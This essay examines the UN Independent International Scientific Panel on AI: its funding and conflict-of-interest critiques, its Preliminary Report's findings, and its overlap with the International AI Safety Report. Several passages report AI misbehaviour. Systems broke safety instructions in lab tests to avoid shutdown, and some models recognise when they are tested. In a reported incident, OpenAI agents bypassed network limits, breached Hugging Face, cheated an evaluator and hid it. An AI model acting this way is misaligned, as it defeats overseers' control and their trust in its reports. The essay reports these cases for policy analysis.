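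The most serious allegation came in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses, naming OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The investigation was by Byline Times itself, a British news outlet. The acknowledgement could cover anything from a distant connection through a charity to a direct financial stake, and it does not establish that anyone changed a finding. For now, it is a stronger reason to want the members' declarations made public than to disbelieve the Panel's reports.

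### Money and staff

The Panel's first publication, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund financed from the fortune of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The secretariat adds that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. It gives no amounts and does not distinguish money from help in kind.

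The amounts matter because the Panel's official costs are estimated at no more than $100,000 a year before travel, so a gift that is small for a government could pay for a large part of its work. Bengio asked governments for more funding at the June briefing. He told them that the members' three-day retreat in Madrid had been vital to the report and that it was "necessary to continue funding such initiatives". The request was awkward because the Panel is meant to be independent of governments.

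Oweke writes that member states also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself. He describes UN agencies competing for mandates and shrinking donations, lobbying governments, and interpreting rules to suit themselves. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a working group that includes all the UN agencies with a role in AI.

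The Preliminary Report names 21 people in the secretariat. Nine are from that office, including its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the whole secretariat. The office handles coordination, fundraising and communications. Another nine, called rapporteurs, come from five other parts of the UN, and the remaining three, who help with editing and drafting, come from the United Nations University. According to the United Nations' FAQ, the secretariat can also give "other substantive support" when the Panel asks for it. That goes beyond the logistics that, by Oweke's account, governments had in mind.

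### The critique of July 2026 and the Panel's safeguards

A week after the Preliminary Report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the public had to take the members' integrity on trust. They said they had no evidence of capture, but readers could not see the donors' conditions, the members' interests, or how the Panel chose its priorities and settled disagreements. They also found it awkward that a body which warns about concentrated power in AI depends on three rich governments and a fund that came from technology wealth.

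Virginia Dignum sat on the High-level Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea. The article discloses that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

Governments have no right to filter the Panel's text as they do the IPCC's summary, a point Tucker and colleagues had thought unclear. The members "exercised full discretion" over the content of the Preliminary Report, and the United Nations states that it does not review or approve their findings. Each member has also promised, as a UN "expert on mission", not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The three drafting staff answer to the Panel on the substance of the text and to the United Nations University only on administrative matters. The UN Scientific Panel on AI does not describe a similar arrangement for the nine rapporteurs.

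These safeguards are good protection against someone giving orders. They do much less about a member who sincerely shares an employer's view of the world, or a secretariat that would rather not upset a donor. Tucker and colleagues proposed measures that would help with both:

- a published method for weighing evidence and handling minority views
- summaries of meetings and responses to expert feedback
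- full declarations of interest from every member
- a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside
- pooled funding, so that nobody can link one government's money to one report
- a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat

They also asked the Panel to show disagreement openly. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but the Preliminary Report presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that members need not endorse every point. Ressa had told governments that dissent "stays visible" during drafting, but no one outside the Panel can see it.

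The comparison with the IPCC only partly supports the critics, because the IPCC also keeps its experts' declarations confidential. Its advantage over the Panel is that it has a known set of rules and a standing committee to review what the experts disclose. For an example of public declarations, Tucker and colleagues turned to the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' forms in a searchable database. The EU's own scientific panel on AI is a closer example. The European Commission announced its 60 members in June 2026. Each of them must draw up a public declaration of interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. So an AI panel can evidently publish its experts' declarations, even when it has more members than the UN Panel.

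The UN Panel does not appear to have followed either example so far. On 21 September 2026 its page about the members still had only short biographies, and there is no sign that the Panel has published rules of procedure. In June the British delegate asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how members and non-members had shared the drafting. The co-chairs did not answer either question at the meeting.

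The Panel's conduct is more reassuring than its paperwork. On the same day in September, it released its first thematic brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), attributes the breach to neglect of basic cybersecurity practices and, more worryingly, to training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The Panel was bluntly criticising a leading American company, on a subject that Ressa had not listed among its plans in June. The brief came out within months of the incident, which the IPCC's procedures would never have allowed. The drawback of this speed is that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel released this one unedited.

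It is easier for the Panel to criticise a company than to criticise the governments that pay for its meetings. The Panel's first full annual report is due in 2027, the same year those governments may decide whether the Panel continues.

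## What the first report found and what it adds to the International AI Safety Report

The Panel wrote its Preliminary Report quickly. The members first met in March 2026, met in person only once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. They released the text on 1 July, five days before the Geneva Dialogue. At the UN's launch briefing, Maria Ressa said that the writing took about a month and a half and that the figures ran only through May. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described the text as a foundation for its first comprehensive report.

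The haste led to some mistakes. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the data cover only the United States. Such mistakes don't affect the main findings, but outside reviewers would probably have caught them. The Panel plans to consult more outside experts from now on.

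The UN's page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI provides the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. This is a little awkward, because the report discusses at length how badly AI serves speakers of other languages.

### What the Panel found

Ressa gave reporters three headlines: AI progress is not slowing, power over AI is concentrating, and nobody can guarantee control of it.

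The UN Scientific Panel on AI measures the pace of progress mostly with benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a software task by the time a human expert would need for it. The length that leading agents can manage doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since.

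In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies built 91% of these models, so a few firms make most decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

The members write that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under human control are lacking. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes a good result less reassuring. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and largely decide which results outsiders see.

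Much of the report is about more ordinary uses of AI. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved thousands from blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. In a Turkish trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in maths practice by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved it by 127%. In a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI, while the tutoring version mostly avoided this harm. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

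The members also count over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' voluntary promises, and conclude that hardly anyone measures their real effects. They do not list the types, so readers cannot check the count or see which have the best evidence behind them.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments that act on AI now must rely on weak evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent harm. The Panel calls this the evidence dilemma. At the launch, Yoshua Bengio gave the example of employment, where a good study of AI's effects takes a year or two and the systems it examined are out of date by the time it appears. The existing studies also disagree. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours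 or wages.

The members list seven subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy
- how AI will change the number and quality of jobs
- how far AI helps private groups or individuals to make chemical and biological weapons, and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle
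- the full effects of the AI supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether governance instruments work
- how people's individual use of AI adds up to effects on society, such as weaker trust or less civic participation

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy vary enormously. Conservative forecasts have AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. In a large survey of economists and other forecasters, described in a footnote to the report, most of the disagreement remained even when they assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they differed about how labour markets would absorb it. Bengio told reporters that economists typically disagree because they have different ideas of how capable AI will become, but the survey suggests that better forecasts of AI capabilities would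 resolve less of the disagreement than he implied.

The dilemma is also much less severe for some harms than for others. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, and governments need little further evidence before acting on those. For uncertain risks, Bengio advised choosing policies that would work whether AI progress stops soon or speeds up. That is sensible, but governments would still have to decide how much to spend on dangers that may never arise.

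### How quickly the report aged

The Panel has a similar problem because it publishes a full report only once a year. In July it reported a best score of 88% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, up from 19% in January 2025. It disclosed only in a chart label that this score covers tiers 1 to 3 and leaves out tier 4, the hardest. A score of 88% leaves little room to measure further progress, so governments will probably learn very little about newer models from these tiers by the time the next annual report comes out for the second Dialogue in May 2027.

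METR's figures will also soon be out of date. If the length of tasks that agents can finish keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow three- to eightfold in the year between the May 2026 figures and the next annual report.

The Panel uses thematic briefs to publish sooner, and has released two since July. The September brief, *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covers the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the Preliminary Report came too early to include. Between May and July, these agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could use.

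The second brief, in November, is about how countries can build AI capacity. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found that countries can do this in several ways besides developing the most advanced models, and that they can use tests written with native speakers to see how well a system works in their own languages.

In July the Panel named the environment, child safety and governance instruments among its planned subjects, but the two briefs are on other subjects. This flexibility is useful, though neither brief is a general update on what AI can do. A government that wants current figures before May 2027 will have to get them from groups such as Epoch AI and METR, which supplied many of the Panel's figures.

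### The International AI Safety Report

A similar report already existed. After the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the British government commissioned Bengio to chair an assessment of the safety of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. The government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* described that edition as "inspired by" the IPCC and said it involved 100 experts from 30 countries, including China and the United States, and from the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

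The current edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. It focuses on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they create and how to manage those risks.

| | Preliminary Report | Safety Report, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks |
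| Mandate | A General Assembly resolution | The Bletchley summit and a British commission |
| Authorship | 40 Panel members | Over 100 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU |
| Length | 58 pages, nine of them references | Several times as long |
| Who answers for the text | The 40 members, by "broad consensus" | The chair and the writers, with advice from the panel |
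| Timing | July, before the Geneva Dialogue | February, before the AI summit in India |

### Does the UN report duplicate it?

There is a good case that the Panel's first report duplicates the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the other. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also lists as contributors three more Panel members, Teresa Ludermir, Bernhard Schölkopf and Balaraman Ravindran, and Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The Panel says general-purpose AI is the "main topic" of its report too. It cites the Safety Report at least seven times, including for that report's best-known idea, the evidence dilemma. A small government with few AI specialists might reasonably ask why it needs a second, shorter report from some of the same people five months later.

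The seven citations also show where the two reports overlap. All are in passages about AI capabilities, safety testing, control, governance and open models, and none are in the chapters on health and education, the economy, human rights, or culture and children. The Safety Report covers some harms in these areas, such as deepfakes and lost jobs, but it does not examine whether AI helps a clinic in Rwanda or a farmer with a small plot, which are more pressing questions for many of the countries that wanted the Panel.

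A favourable review from Fudan University in Shanghai, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), praises the Panel for putting developing countries at the centre of governance rather than treating them merely as recipients of technology. It also lists subjects that need more work, including export controls on chips, copyright, and liability when an AI agent causes damage.

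The Panel distinguishes itself more by its authority. It describes other assessments as "limited by geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity" and itself as the only standing UN body with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI. The criticism about continuity is weak against the Safety Report, which had appeared three times by February 2026, while governments may decide in 2027 whether the Panel continues. The claim to authority is stronger, because 117 countries voted for the Panel's members, about four times as many as nominated advisers for the Safety Report. However, the United States, which has most of the computing power, was not among them.

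Compared with the Safety Report, the UN report adds little on the risks of the most advanced systems beyond newer figures. It adds much more on development, languages, children and human rights. It also gives governments that had no part in the Safety Report an assessment they helped to create.

### Whose evidence, and whose disagreements

The Panel warns that AI developers test their own products, but Tucker and colleagues objected in July that the Panel's own claims about capabilities rest on evidence from developers or groups close to them. Their two examples, benchmark scores and the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, are not the best ones, because most of those figures come from Epoch AI and METR. Neither group builds the leading models, although METR depends on developers for some of its access to them.

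The objection is stronger against the report's box on Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software. The Panel's only cited sources for what the model discovered are Anthropic and Mozilla, which used the model to find bugs in its Firefox browser. The claims may well be right, but the Panel does not tell readers that the evidence comes from the developer and a partner.

Tucker and colleagues also thought that the Panel had played down its disagreements. The report does show some, such as the one between the American and Danish studies of jobs. But on loss of control, probably the most disputed subject, it has no comparable account of the views of experts who think a catastrophe very unlikely. It also lacks a confidence scale like the IPCC's to show how strong the evidence for each finding is.

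The September brief was better in this respect. It acknowledges that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others dismiss it, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of its likelihood (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*).

Their complaint that catastrophic risk crowds out existing harms is less convincing. Five of the eight sections in the report's main chapter on evidence are about inequality between countries and languages, the conditions for useful AI, disinformation and human rights. The complaint applies better to the publicity, because the UN's page presents the failure of safeguards to keep up with AI capabilities as the report's central warning. The Panel does not explain how it ranked its subjects, so readers cannot tell whether this emphasis reflects the evidence or the interests of its best-known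 members.

They also wanted more on existing laws, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. The Panel writes that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. But it says very little about how any particular law has worked, and that information would have been more useful to a government than the number 40.

### Who is responsible for what AI does

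The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this with older definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored only the second in its AI Act. The Panel's definition mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy it into their policies and overlook the companies responsible.

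Salvaggio is right about the definition, and some of the report's prose has the same fault. The members write that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy, the art of offering exaggerated flattery", as if the chatbots had taken it up by themselves, when companies trained them. But elsewhere the members blame harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions", as Salvaggio acknowledges, and call AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". A government that read the whole report would not conclude that nobody is responsible, but copying only the definition into a law might cause a problem.

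Tucker and colleagues made a similar argument about the September brief. In their view, the agents at OpenAI did what their developers had built them to do. Harmful shortcuts were the logical result, they argued, because OpenAI had given the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They wanted the Panel to treat the breach as corporate misconduct and focus on legal liability.

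This dispute is partly about words, since an agent that takes harmful shortcuts to its goal is a standard example of what AI researchers call misalignment. The UN Scientific Panel on AI also blamed neglected cybersecurity, and the brief discusses liability, including how hard it can be to prove causation or to make one firm pay for a very large loss. Lawsuits can give a company a reason to be careful, but they don't provide a way to train an agent that follows instructions, so governments will probably need both liability and better training methods.

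### The remedy for concentration

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, finds a contradiction in the report. The Panel warns that a few companies control AI, but it also wants poorer countries to adopt AI quickly and attract private investment in it. A country could build its own data centres and still run them on Nvidia chips, Amazon's cloud software and OpenAI's models. A global fund for AI could deepen this dependence if the same companies contributed much of the computing power and training.

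McNeil overstates the Panel's position when he calls the fund its "proposed response". The Panel writes in one sentence that financing of this kind, including the fund Guterres has proposed, "may help". McNeil also faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control, but its mandate forbids it to recommend any reforms. His main point is still valid, and the members partly concede it when they write that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over them.

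The November brief comes closer to an answer. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel wrote that countries can build narrower systems for specific tasks, or adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It added that data is the most reusable investment a country can make and currently gets the least money. A country that holds good data in its own languages and runs a downloaded model does not need a foreign company's permission to keep using that model. But the Panel also suggests renting computing power as a cheap way to adapt such models, and much of that computing power would have to come from the large cloud companies.
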